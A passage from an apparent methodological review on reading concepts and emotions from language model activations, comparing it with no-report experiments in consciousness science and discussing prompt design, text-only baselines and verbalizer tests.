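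Removing the report might also remove part of the experience. Duman and colleagues suggest that people may not become fully conscious of some things, especially abstract ones, until they try to express them. Their example is a person who sees an unfamiliar vehicle and is then asked, "Did you see the Terrafugia?" The question prompts an interpretation that changes what the person thinks they saw. If so, a signal that disappears when the question is removed could have belonged to a real state that the question helped create. Chen and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind for the loss of the P3b and found evidence against it.

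### Whether anything can replace the report

*Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science* (Michel, 2017) gives the general argument against relying on reports. To report an experience, a person has to introspect, which here means selecting something they are conscious of so that they can report it. Any brain activity that introspection requires will therefore be present whenever researchers use reports to detect an experience, even if the experience itself does not require that activity. So any supposed signature of consciousness found through reports could instead be a signature of introspection.

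The argument shows only that such a signal could be an artefact. Michel would call one an artefact only if it appears with reports, disappears without them, and is linked to introspection by separate evidence. For the prefrontal cortex, that evidence includes seven patients with prefrontal damage who discriminated stimuli as well as healthy people but were worse at judging their own accuracy. Prefrontal activity also does not increase in REM sleep, when people dream vividly, but does in lucid dreams, when they know they are dreaming.

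This is suggestive, but the same activity could serve both introspection and experience. Michel later became more sympathetic to the frontal theories. In *Minority Reports* (2019), Michel and Morales argued that the requirement to report does not satisfactorily explain why brain activity differs between conscious and unconscious trials, since in many of the experiments subjects also press a button on trials where they saw nothing.

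Some researchers think reports are indispensable. Phillips quotes Marcel's view that a person's report is the only real criterion of experience. A person has cognitive access to an experience when its content is available for reasoning, report and action. Cohen and Dennett argued that the idea of experience without such access is unscientific because no experiment could confirm or refute it. Phillips replies that the opposite idea, that experience requires access, is just as hard to test. Researchers must start with cases that everyone accepts as conscious, and they recognise those cases by what people say and do, which is also evidence of access.

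This leaves a problem of calibration. To check an instrument, a researcher compares it with another valid way of detecting the same thing. Sceptics such as Irvine argue that if introspection is the only valid way of detecting experience, nobody can tell when it goes wrong. Michel answers in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that procedures that rest on different assumptions can support each other when they agree, because their agreement would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

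Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when they rest on different assumptions. Suppose that two yes-or-no measures are each wrong on 20% of trials. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same trial only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If a single cause produces all the errors, both are wrong on the same 20% of trials, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right. An eye signal that researchers have tuned to match reports is somewhere between these cases. A slip of the finger will not affect the eyes, but a systematic bias in the reports could carry over to the signal.

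*Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) finds Michel's answer incomplete and proposes treating consciousness as a natural kind. Phillips discusses an earlier version of this approach, in which researchers collect many possible signs of consciousness and look for groups of signs that reliably occur together. Phillips doubts that this would end the dispute. If the signs formed two groups, one theorist could take the first group as evidence of experience without access, while another could attribute it to processing that is not yet conscious.

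*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* proposes a more modest method. Researchers would trust reports only under normal viewing conditions, where almost everyone thinks they are reliable. They would then keep the experience stable, vary the task or the report, and exclude any brain activity that changes. Pitts and colleagues' comparison of their second and third phases, which counted against the P3, already had roughly this form. The method cannot show that the brain activity left after these exclusions is part of the experience.

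### The same problems in a language model

A researcher can read a language model's activations before it starts to answer. This removes the report, but the model may already be preparing it. In the experiment on tense, the question made "past" appear before the model had answered. Removing the preparation requires removing the question. The model still has to predict the next token, so this gives it a different task, and a reading that disappears may have depended on the old one. Its disappearance does not show that the earlier reading was false. The safer conclusion is that the model held the concept in that form when the question required it, and that there is no evidence that it does so otherwise.

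Calibration is easier for some concepts in language models than for human experience. Whether a passage is in Spanish does not depend on the model's answer, so a researcher can train and test a probe without using the model's reports. However, the label describes the text, not how the model interprets it. The two can differ for a state such as taking a conversation to be a test, since a model may mistake a real conversation for one. If the researcher instead uses the model's answers as labels, the probe can learn the errors in those answers. A related objection to the Jacobian lens is that scoring words by their effect on the output builds reportability into its definition.

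How much a second readout adds therefore depends on how it was trained. Two probes trained on the same labels can share every mistake in those labels, so their agreement adds little evidence. A probe trained on labelled passages and a verbalizer trained to reconstruct activations have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence, unless both are just responding to the same words in the prompt.

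## Designing prompts that do not ask for the concept

The no-report experiments on people suggest several ways to write a prompt that neither names a concept nor asks for it. Most of these methods are easier to use on a language model than on people, because every run can start from an empty context and differ from the last by one sentence.

### What a later question cannot change

People who expect a question at the end of an experiment may behave differently from the start. In a model that reads from left to right, the words of a question cannot affect anything that comes before them. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a study of models that process images and text, rely on this when they build their readout: a change to the activation at one position has exactly zero effect on every earlier position. So for any layer ℓ and any position s inside a passage,

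h_ℓ,s(passage + question) = h_ℓ,s(passage)

Asking a question after the passage therefore leaves the activations over the passage unchanged. A researcher can record those activations for a Spanish passage, then append a question about its language and check the answer. Putting the question first can change the activations, so comparing the two orders over the same passage tokens measures the question's effect.

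This advantage can be lost if an average includes the question's tokens or the position just before the answer, because those positions carry the question's influence. The text after a passage can also change how the tokenizer splits the passage's last word, so the researcher should check that the two token sequences are identical through the last position read.

A correct answer to the later question shows that the model can identify the language, but not that it did so while reading the passage. When the model reaches the question, attention gives it access to the whole passage, so it may identify the language only then.

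Models that accept images offer a second place to take readings without the question's influence. In the models Huang and Wang studied, one network processes the image before a second network combines the result with the text, so readings from the first network cannot reflect the question, wherever it appears in the prompt. In the second network, the question changed which concepts were readable, such as an object's identity or its colour. Huang and Wang also followed a model through training and found that concepts became readable early, but the question did not reliably select among them until later. Sensitivity to the question therefore has to be measured in each model, since one version of a model may respond to it much less than the next.

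### What earlier text and training can still do

Any text before the passage can still affect the reading, including earlier messages, worked examples and the system prompt, which is text a developer places ahead of the conversation. For example, a system prompt that tells the model it is a translation assistant makes the language of every passage relevant before anyone has asked about it. The simplest precaution is to repeat the experiment without the system prompt.

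Editing the prompt does not remove habits the model learned in training. Companies train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to answer as an assistant. An assistant nearly always has to respond to what it reads, so it may start preparing the response early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version on a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and says the pain is gone. The team read the lens at the word "is" in the remark about the pain, before the user had asked for anything. At a dose of 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's top entries included "safe" and "maximum". At 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, they included "unsafe" and "WARNING". The base model's entries were "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

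The team found the same difference across ten messages in which users innocently described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, and nine that mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical. Words for danger or sympathy ranked high in both models once the reply began, but they usually ranked at or near the top while the model was still processing the user's message only in the post-trained model. In seven other prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item and keep it secret, and the post-trained model's eventual choice typically appeared in the lens before its turn started. These sets are small, and the team wrote the prompts to provoke such reactions, so the results show that anticipation happens but not how common it is.

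This case is the closest parallel to the bored monkey, which may form thoughts about a pattern although nobody requires it to. Here, though, researchers can look for the extra activity directly by running the same text through the base model. If "unsafe" appears only after post-training, the reading probably reflects the assistant's reaction and would not appear in every model that understood the sentence. It may still be a correct reading of the model people use. Researchers could still claim that the assistant registers the danger without being asked, but not that understanding the text requires that concept. Because post-training changes much else about a model, it is also worth presenting the same text as material to be copied, which gives the assistant less reason to prepare advice.

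### Giving the model something else to do

In the experiments by Pitts and colleagues, people looked at a stimulus that had nothing to do with their task. A researcher can do the same with a model in four steps:

1. Write a passage that carries the concept and a matched passage that does not.
2. Set a task for which the concept is useless, and put the same instruction before both passages.
3. Choose the layers and token positions to read before looking at any results.
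4. Compare the scores for the two passages.

The third step matters because a word has many chances to appear in a readout by accident. In some of the lens experiments, a trial counted as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and any position in the copied text. This rule was acceptable only because trials without an instruction, scored the same way, produced almost no positives.

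For the second step, continuing a passage does not count as an unrelated task, because almost any property of a text helps predict the next word. When "Spanish" appeared in the lens during continuation, the model did not have to name the language but still needed information about it. The word also appeared when the model had to say whether the passage switched languages partway through, which requires the same kind of information. Copying an unrelated sentence is a better task because the next word is already in the prompt, so the concept doesn't help predict it.

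The task should also be easy, because a demanding one can keep a concept out of the readout at particular tokens. The same team asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, the second concept was among the lens's top ten entries at 46% of the tokens where the first was, close to the 53% expected if the two appeared independently. When they were a concept and a sum to work out, the overlap was only 9%, against an expected 29%. The answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the text on 95% of trials when the model had only the sum to think about, and on 72% when it also had to think about the concept. A concept's absence during mental arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that the model never represents it.

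### Implying the concept without naming it

Leaving the concept's name out of the passage prevents the simplest kind of copying. One item in the Claude experiments describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The researcher should also check the passage for translations of the name, related forms such as "French", and fragments of it that the tokenizer might produce.

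Association is harder to exclude. When the model had processed only the word "shark" at the start of a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why people's names can have a similar effect in a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and many other facts about him before it is clear which of these will be needed. A reading of "France" after "croissants" could likewise come from association, without the model having combined the clues.

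A good control passage keeps the suggestive words but removes the implication. If the original implies France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, the control could put the croissants in an Ohio bakery with a poster of the Louvre on its wall. If "France" scores equally high in both versions, association is enough to explain the score. Reading from left to right also helps, because one run gives a separate reading after each clue. A score that jumps at "croissants" and then stays level suggests association with that word, whereas a score that rises as the clues accumulate fits inference better but does not prove it, since several weak associations can also add up.

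Concepts can also carry over from earlier text. When a list changed from animals to colours, colour words dominated the lens after a single colour, and each old category disappeared within a few words. A passage on a neutral topic may therefore remove some earlier concepts, but running every item in a fresh context is safer because a word mentioned earlier can reappear while the model is doing something else.

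The researcher also needs to know that the model can work out the implication. In the experiment on naming and avoiding a concept, the team kept only items for which the model, when asked, gave the implied answer with a probability of at least 0.85. Researchers can do this screening in a separate context, so the question never appears in the one where they take the reading. This screening favours easy items, so the results may not hold for subtler implications.

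When a prompt cannot avoid the relevant words, it can name every alternative equally. In one experiment, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B and stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, so copying alone would have favoured neither. At the end of the prompt, however, words such as "repeat" were strong in the lens after a happy outcome, and words such as "switch" were strong after a sad one.

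### One text, several tasks

The line-length experiment is the most useful comparison of tasks because it separates using a piece of information, saying it, and needing it as an explicit step, which usually go together. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue the text, to state the length of a line, and to give the first letter of that number's name. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly all of the eleven passages.

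| Task | Does it depend on line length? | Does the model output a number? | Numbers in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right column | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Say how many characters a line has | Yes | Yes | A moderate amount |
| Give the first letter of that number's name | Yes | No | The most |

In the third task, the right answer for a line of 46 characters is "F", for "forty-six", so the model never states the number. Yet number tokens appeared at more positions than when it had to state the number. Preparing to say a number therefore cannot fully explain the readings. In brain experiments, requiring a button press usually mixes the relevance of a stimulus with the need to report it. This task separates the two, and relevance alone was enough to bring numbers into the readout.

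However, the measurement could be stricter. In the passage the team illustrates, they counted any two-digit number or number word among the top three entries, whether or not it was correct. Some of those entries may have been a general response to a question about numbers. A control passage with lines of a different length would show how much the reading depends on the actual count.

Grammatical and stylistic properties behaved much like line length. In one passage the next word had to be an adjective, and the model produced "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the question asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related entries appeared at three positions. The team repeated the comparison with dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. Each time, the model's next word fitted the property (it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", for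 example), but the property's name appeared at few or no positions unless the question asked for it.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, interpret these results as information moving from an automatic form to an accessible one on demand. Their interpretation fits the data, but the experiments do not distinguish it from a simpler one, in which the question makes the model compute a verbal label from information it already had in another form.

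### Instructions to think of a concept, or not to

In another design, researchers tell the model to hold a concept in mind while it copies an unrelated sentence. Because the concept is in the instruction, this design cannot show an unprompted state, but it can measure how large a reading an instruction or a mention can produce by itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* introduced a version in which Claude models were told to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The experimenters compared the activations over the copied sentence with a direction representing that word. The match was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but still above baseline. Offering a reward for thinking about the word gave similar results to a direct instruction, and the basic pattern held in every model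 tested.

The comparison also works in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In each model, the direction for the word was the activation after a request to describe that word, minus the average for other words. The score measured how closely this direction aligned with the activations over the copied sentence, using cosine similarity. The baseline was the score for unrelated concepts. Every model scored above the baseline with "think about" and near it, often slightly above, with "don't think about". The difference was much smaller for sentences that only affirmed or denied something about the word, such as whether it exists, so the word "don't" alone cannot explain the gap.

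Nanda was surprised that such instructions worked and had no good hypothesis about the mechanism. One simple possible explanation is that the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to, and the model's attention then brings more or less of the concept to the positions where it copies the sentence. This would not require the model to monitor its own states, so the effect does not by itself show that models control their thoughts. The open-weight results somewhat favour the attention explanation, because the effect appears even in models with fewer than a billion parameters and the gap shows no clear trend with size. Confirming it would require tracing the attention circuits.

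The two ways of measuring give different results for "don't think" instructions. In the lens experiments, a forbidden concept appeared about as often as one that was merely mentioned, whereas in the open-weight models the score fell almost to baseline. The scoring probably explains part of this difference, because a concept that ranks first at a single token counts fully under the lens rule but adds little to an average over the whole sentence. The wording of the instruction also matters. Telling Claude models that a concept was irrelevant to the task suppressed it well below the level of a mere mention, but the same wording gave no extra control in the open-weight models. When the task was to count characters silently, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true line width in Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how the instruction was phrased. Results from an experiment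 that uses only one phrasing may therefore be due to that phrasing.

An instruction can also bring in concepts that it never names. The lens team asked models to copy a sentence without thinking about one of 40 concepts. The concept appeared anyway in nearly every trial, and so did words beginning with "fail" (93% of trials) and the word "damn" (82%). In the base model, the figures for these words were 17% and 30%. The words did not appear in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. The team tentatively takes this as a sign that the assistant registers its own failure. But it has not shown that the words depend on the failure, so they could be a prompt artifact, produced by the instruction itself. Comparing failed trials with successful ones would help to decide, but these prompts produced hardly any successes.

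### Separating the passage from the question

Suppose a researcher has written passages that imply a concept and matched passages that do not, and places a question about the concept before half of each set. The readout gives a score between 0 and 1. The mean scores below are invented.

| | Concept not implied | Concept implied |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Question before the passage | 0.45 | 0.80 |

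When no question is asked, the effect of the content is 0.42 − 0.10 = 0.32. Nobody asked for the concept in either condition, so this difference is evidence for an unprompted reading, provided nothing earlier in the context called for the concept. It does not yet show that the model inferred the concept, because the different wording of the two passages may be enough to produce the gap. It also does not show that the model uses the concept.

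When the passage lacks the concept, adding the question raises the score by 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. This increase is the prompt artifact, since the passage gives no reason for the concept to be there. It is large enough that a passage without the concept scores higher after a question (0.45) than a passage with the concept does without one (0.42). A researcher who tested only the bottom row and counted anything above 0.40 as a detection would therefore detect the concept whether or not the passage contained it.

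The interaction measures how much the question changes the effect of content on the readout. The content adds 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 with the question and 0.32 without it, so the interaction is 0.35 − 0.32 = 0.03. The question raises the readout by nearly the same amount for both kinds of passage, and there is little sign that it helps the model find the concept where the passage implies it. For line length or tense, one would expect almost no content effect without the question (top row) and a clear one with it (bottom row). That pattern would support a claim only about the model when it is asked.

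An interaction of 0.03 is also too small to be strong evidence. If each cell held 50 separate passages and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.06, twice the estimate. The content effect would have a standard error of 0.04 and would be clearly above zero. The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the scores are probabilities and the researcher converts them to log-odds, the content effect falls from 1.87 without the question to 1.59 with it, so the interaction becomes negative. The content effect is positive on both scales.

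The 0.35 may have two sources, because a question such as "Is this passage about France?" both names the concept and makes it relevant. A third row, in which the prompt mentions France but asks nothing about it, would separate them. If the passages that do not imply France scored about 0.40 in that row, most of the question's effect would come from the word "France" alone, and asking which country the passage is about instead should remove much of that effect.

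## Testing whether the text alone explains the reading

A program that only counts words could identify a passage as Spanish even if the passage never names its language. So even with a well-written prompt, it is unclear how much of a readout's accuracy depends on the model rather than the text alone. Researchers can test this with an input-only baseline, a predictor that sees the text but not the activations. They train or prompt the strongest one available, test it on the same labels as the readout, and measure how much the readout adds beyond the baseline.

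*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a constant guess of the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The paper then reports

added information = probe accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a model's activations sorted texts into ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A classifier that used only word counts reached 54.6%, so most of the probe's accuracy was achievable without the model, and the activations added 9 percentage points.

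The comparison can easily favour one side. A researcher who tries every layer and keeps the best gives the probe dozens of chances and the baseline only one, so it is better to choose the layer on the training data, as *Why2Speak* (2026) does. The baseline should also get exactly as much text as the model had. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which looks for information about later events in a story, cuts off the baseline's text at the character where it takes the activation.

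*Why2Speak*, which studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent, shows why the cutoff matters. Before a model reasoned, probes for the decision did only slightly better than word counts from the prompt. After it reasoned, they did much better, and the paper plausibly concludes that the reasoning added information about the decision. But the baseline still used only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning the model had written, so a classifier given that reasoning might close much of the gap.

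### Choosing the baseline

| Baseline | What it can use | What its success would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Nothing in the text | Uneven numbers of each label |
| Surface statistics | Length, punctuation, average word length | Differences in format |
| Word counts | Which words appear, in any order | Differences in vocabulary |
| Character sequences | Fragments of words | Spelling and word forms |
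| Average input embedding | The model's stored entry for each token, before any layer runs | The meanings of single words |
| Text-embedding model | The whole text, summarised by another network | Whatever that summary keeps |
| Full language model | The whole text, plus its own knowledge | Anything a capable reader could work out |

The usual starting point is a simple classifier trained on word counts. The standard version uses TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and the classifier learns how strongly each word predicts each label. Several baselines are worth running because the strongest one is hard to guess. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which looked for signs that a prompt was unsafe, baselines using sequences of three to five characters did better than those using whole words or word pairs.

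The weak baselines in the table, such as word counts, test whether the reading needed any inference. If word counts match the readout, there is no reason to think the model inferred anything. If only a full language model matches it, finding the property takes some inference, and the model under study may have made that inference. Strong baselines, such as a full language model, test whether the readout reveals anything that a reader of the text couldn't have found.

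### What a match leaves open

A model's activations depend only on its input text, so a good enough baseline will match any readout of a property that the text determines. Suppose a second language model reads our passage and answers "Spanish" as reliably as a probe does. This refutes the claim that the probe gave us privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. But it doesn't show that the first model failed to identify the language, since both models may have recognised it.

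A readout that beats a baseline shows only that this particular baseline performed worse. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* states that its test can establish an advantage over the chosen text predictors, but not that the text lacks the information.

Privileged information is easier to test for when the label describes the model rather than the text. Two models given the same question may represent different answers as true. Someone who sees only the question cannot tell which answer a given model represents as true without assuming that the model resembles others.

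### Can a verbalizer tell us more than its input?

That assumption explains much of the success of the verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested. In their six sets of factual questions, the target model reads about a subject, and the verbalizer answers the question from the target's activations. LIT was trained for the task and received the activations at every token, while Patchscopes had no such training and received only one activation. The baseline was the same underlying model given the text and the question.

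With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% across datasets, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT still beat the baseline on some datasets. For example, it scored 84% against 76% with Llama at identifying which sport an athlete plays.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a verbalizer could be working from a reconstruction of the text. They trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy across the six datasets again averaged 64%. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to explain LIT's score, although this doesn't show that LIT worked that way.

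To find out whose knowledge a verbalizer reports, the team needed facts that only the target knew. They invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. There were three versions:

- In the first, the attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to the names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only baseline 36%.
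- In the second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.
- In the third, the names and the attributes were both invented. Neither verbalizer gave a single correct answer.

The 72% would have looked like strong evidence of privileged information if the first version had been the only one.

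The team then trained the verbalizer itself on a larger set of invented people. Its accuracy averaged 24% across the six attributes when the target also knew the facts and 27% when the target knew none of them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the second case. The exact figures mean little, because each attribute had ten or fewer possible values and guessing would sometimes succeed, but there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

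Not every verbalizer fails this way. *Activation Oracles* trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks and found that they could recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired through fine-tuning and that the input text did not mention. A reader with only the text could not do this, which suggests that the earlier failures came from how those verbalizers were trained rather than from the whole approach.

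Li and colleagues recommend testing verbalizers on knowledge specific to the target, which can come from fine-tuning or a difference in training cutoffs. They also suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it probably read that answer from them. The second test is better because a verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge will give the wrong answer.

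### Labels made from the model's own activations

A label can be computed from a model's activations and still be predictable from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two experiments that missed this possibility. The first, by Ji-An and colleagues, used sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", some of which describe wrongdoing. The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups by where their activations fell along some direction, then showed the model several sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it had access to its own activations.

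In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing. The model could therefore have predicted the labels by separating good behaviour from bad in the text, without reading its activations. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe. The probe still produced a direction, but the sentences' positions along it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

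The other version used the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the average input embedding of each sentence, before any layer had processed it. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome, which contradicts the model's knowledge that it is Paris. Labels with three grades recorded how strongly each belief showed up in the activations. The models predicted their own grades with 42% to 54% accuracy. Classifiers given only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with no information about the conflict between them, reached 50% to 57%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common the names are. This comparison is less evenly matched than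 the first, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30.

These two results remove the reason for believing that the models have access to their activations, since the text was enough to produce the original scores. Neither result proves that the models lack this access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that can inspect itself. In a separate experiment, the same team tested whether models can detect changes that researchers make to their activations, which the text does not reveal.

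### Breaking the link between text and label

The remedy is to build a test set on which the text-only predictor fails. For example, "the nurse thanked the patient" and "the patient thanked the nurse" contain the same words but differ in who is grateful. A word-count classifier has to give both sentences the same answer, so it can be right about only one sentence in each such pair. A probe that does better must be using something other than vocabulary.

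Pairs like these are not always possible, but other changes can serve the same purpose. A paraphrase replaces the words but keeps the meaning, so the reading should stay the same. If the typical vocabulary of two classes is swapped, a probe that relies on vocabulary will give wrong answers. If whole topics are held out for the test, a probe that has learned to link funerals with grief won't be tested on more funerals. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed for information about who wrote a text, held out whole groups of texts from the same source for a similar reason. After any of these changes, the researcher should rerun the baseline, because a score still above chance means some cue remains.

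*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a strict standard for labels that record whether a model saw a test question during training, which is a fact about the model. Someone shown only the text of a question should be unable to tell, better than chance, whether it came from the seen or unseen set. Researchers can meet this standard exactly by dividing one pool of questions at random and training the model on half. When that is impossible, they can commission new questions to match the old ones, or compare the training and held-out parts of the same collection.

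Many existing tests compare texts written before the model's training ended with texts written afterward. The two sets differ in topic and style, so a classifier that doesn't use the model at all can separate them well. Braun discusses a probe that scored 69.8 on a test of this kind, where chance is 50. The probe scored only 54.0 and 51.9 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with both sets drawn from the same dataset. Because the models also differed, the way the sets were built may not explain the whole drop.

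A text baseline is also an estimate and has its own error. In Braun's experiments, the correction for differences between the texts varied more across random splits than the statistical test allowed for. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which is normally convincing. When Braun included the uncertainty in the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun found no evidence that any of the models had seen the questions.

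### When only the order gives the answer

An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, shows how much a well-chosen baseline can establish. The model read about 4,000 invented transcripts of an agent using a login system. Three failed logins lock the account, and logging out resets the count. The session is always in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". The transcripts never name the state, so a reader has to work it out from the events.

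A linear probe correctly identified the state 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state was right 20% of the time, but a predictor given only the transcript reached 76.9%, so most of the probe's success could have come from the text's vocabulary.

The experimenters then looked at the cases where the same events in another order would lead to a different state. Logging in and then out, for example, ends differently from logging out and then in. No method that ignores order can do better than to pick the most common state for each collection of events. Its maximum accuracy is therefore

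ceiling = Σ_b P(b) · max_z P(z | b)

where b is a collection of events without their order and z is the state. If a collection leads to two states equally often, it contributes a success rate of 50%. Across these transcripts the ceiling was 60.4%. A word-based predictor reached 53%, and the probe reached 80.8%.

Exceeding the ceiling is a much stronger result than beating one particular classifier, because the ceiling applies to every order-blind method. The probe's input was a single activation, so the model itself must have combined the events in a way that depended on their order.

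The result still gives us no information beyond what is in the transcript, since a short program that applies the login rules to the transcript would score 100%. It also doesn't show that the model followed the whole protocol. The model could have relied on the most recent login or logout, which often determines the answer. A baseline that sees only the last few events in order would test this. The errors are consistent with such a shortcut. Where order mattered, the probe could not distinguish "two failures" from "locked", which requires counting. It chose correctly between those two 50.8% of the time, and 56% of the time in a second set of transcripts that stated the rules at the start.

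The model probably had no clear belief for the probe to read when these errors occurred, so the probe was guessing. The probe often labeled the state "locked" with high confidence after only two failures. If the model had mistakenly believed this, the probe would have been detecting something a reader of the transcript could not see. To check, the experimenters trained two more probes on separate halves of the data, both of which should have found any definite wrong belief. On the cases where the original probe had confused these two states, the new probes agreed with each other only 34% of the time.

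### Whose emotion is it?

Emotion is harder to test because a text can mention an emotion, describe someone who has it, or give the model a reason to respond with it, and all three often occur together. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that when the test texts contain words like "furious", a probe meant to detect anger may instead detect words that name it.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) gives a fairly good answer to whether the text alone explains a probe's reading. It used 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them, and varied the topics so that grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Probes on six models separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly, and their accuracy in choosing among eight emotions was only 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words. The paper argues that vocabulary cannot explain the readings, because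 a keyword search found almost no emotion words in the scenes. That goes too far, since a word like "funeral" is not an emotion word but still suggests grief. A fairer comparison would be a word-count classifier trained on some topics and tested on others.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built readouts for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. The team averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions to get each emotion's direction. The main axis along which these directions differ runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings.

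We can infer little about Claude from this correlation alone. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple text-embedding model might show a similar arrangement if given the same stories, or even just the emotion words. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two open models, but these replications cannot rule out the text as the explanation, because that explanation would apply equally to every model.

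A version of the earlier Tylenol message in which the user says they feel great is better evidence because only the dose changes. In the later layers, the readout for "terrified" was higher at the dangerous dose, even on the user's cheerful words, so it can't have reflected the user's stated mood. The early layers showed no clear difference. The model had apparently combined the dose with the surrounding text.

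It remains unclear whose terror this would be. Separating the possibilities takes different texts:

| Condition | Example | What a high "afraid" reading could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Text about an emotion | An encyclopaedia entry on fear | The topic is fear |
| A character's emotion | A frightened climber talks to a calm guide | The model attributes fear to the climber |
| The model's own reaction | A cheerful user describes something dangerous | The assistant is preparing an alarmed reply |

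Sofroniew and colleagues tested part of this with eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from the reply one would expect. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the assistant's reply (0.11). The later readings predicted the reply's emotional tone better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones. Averaging over the whole conversation would have mixed the two sets of readings. Eight messages is a small sample, but the result is another reason to fix the token position in advance.

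The team found no emotion readout reserved for the assistant. One set of directions tracked the emotions of whoever was speaking and another tracked those of the other party, and both worked the same way when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". The team also trained a probe to find an emotion that a character keeps throughout a conversation, whether or not it shows. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the team suspected that it had learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

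Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that these readouts may be closer to beliefs about what a character feels, with the assistant as one of the characters. Similarly, an actor has to keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. The same directions are active when the assistant expresses sadness in its normal voice and when a user asks it to play someone sad.

The input text can still explain the reading after emotion words are removed from it. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* guided a model to express different emotions about each of a set of texts without emotion words, and attributed the differences in its activations to an emotion mechanism. But if the guidance is an instruction, it is also part of the input, and the model may be representing the emotion it was told to express.

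Williams's argument identifies an alternative explanation that researchers must rule out before claiming that a reading reflects the model's own emotional state. It does not show that the model has no such state, because people also use some of the same machinery for their own feelings and other people's. Williams suggests a control for another readout, a direction in the activations that tracks how well a model is doing at its task. Researchers could have the model watch someone else attempt the task and check whether the reading tracks that person's success in the same way.

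## Testing whether a fitted readout supplied its own answer

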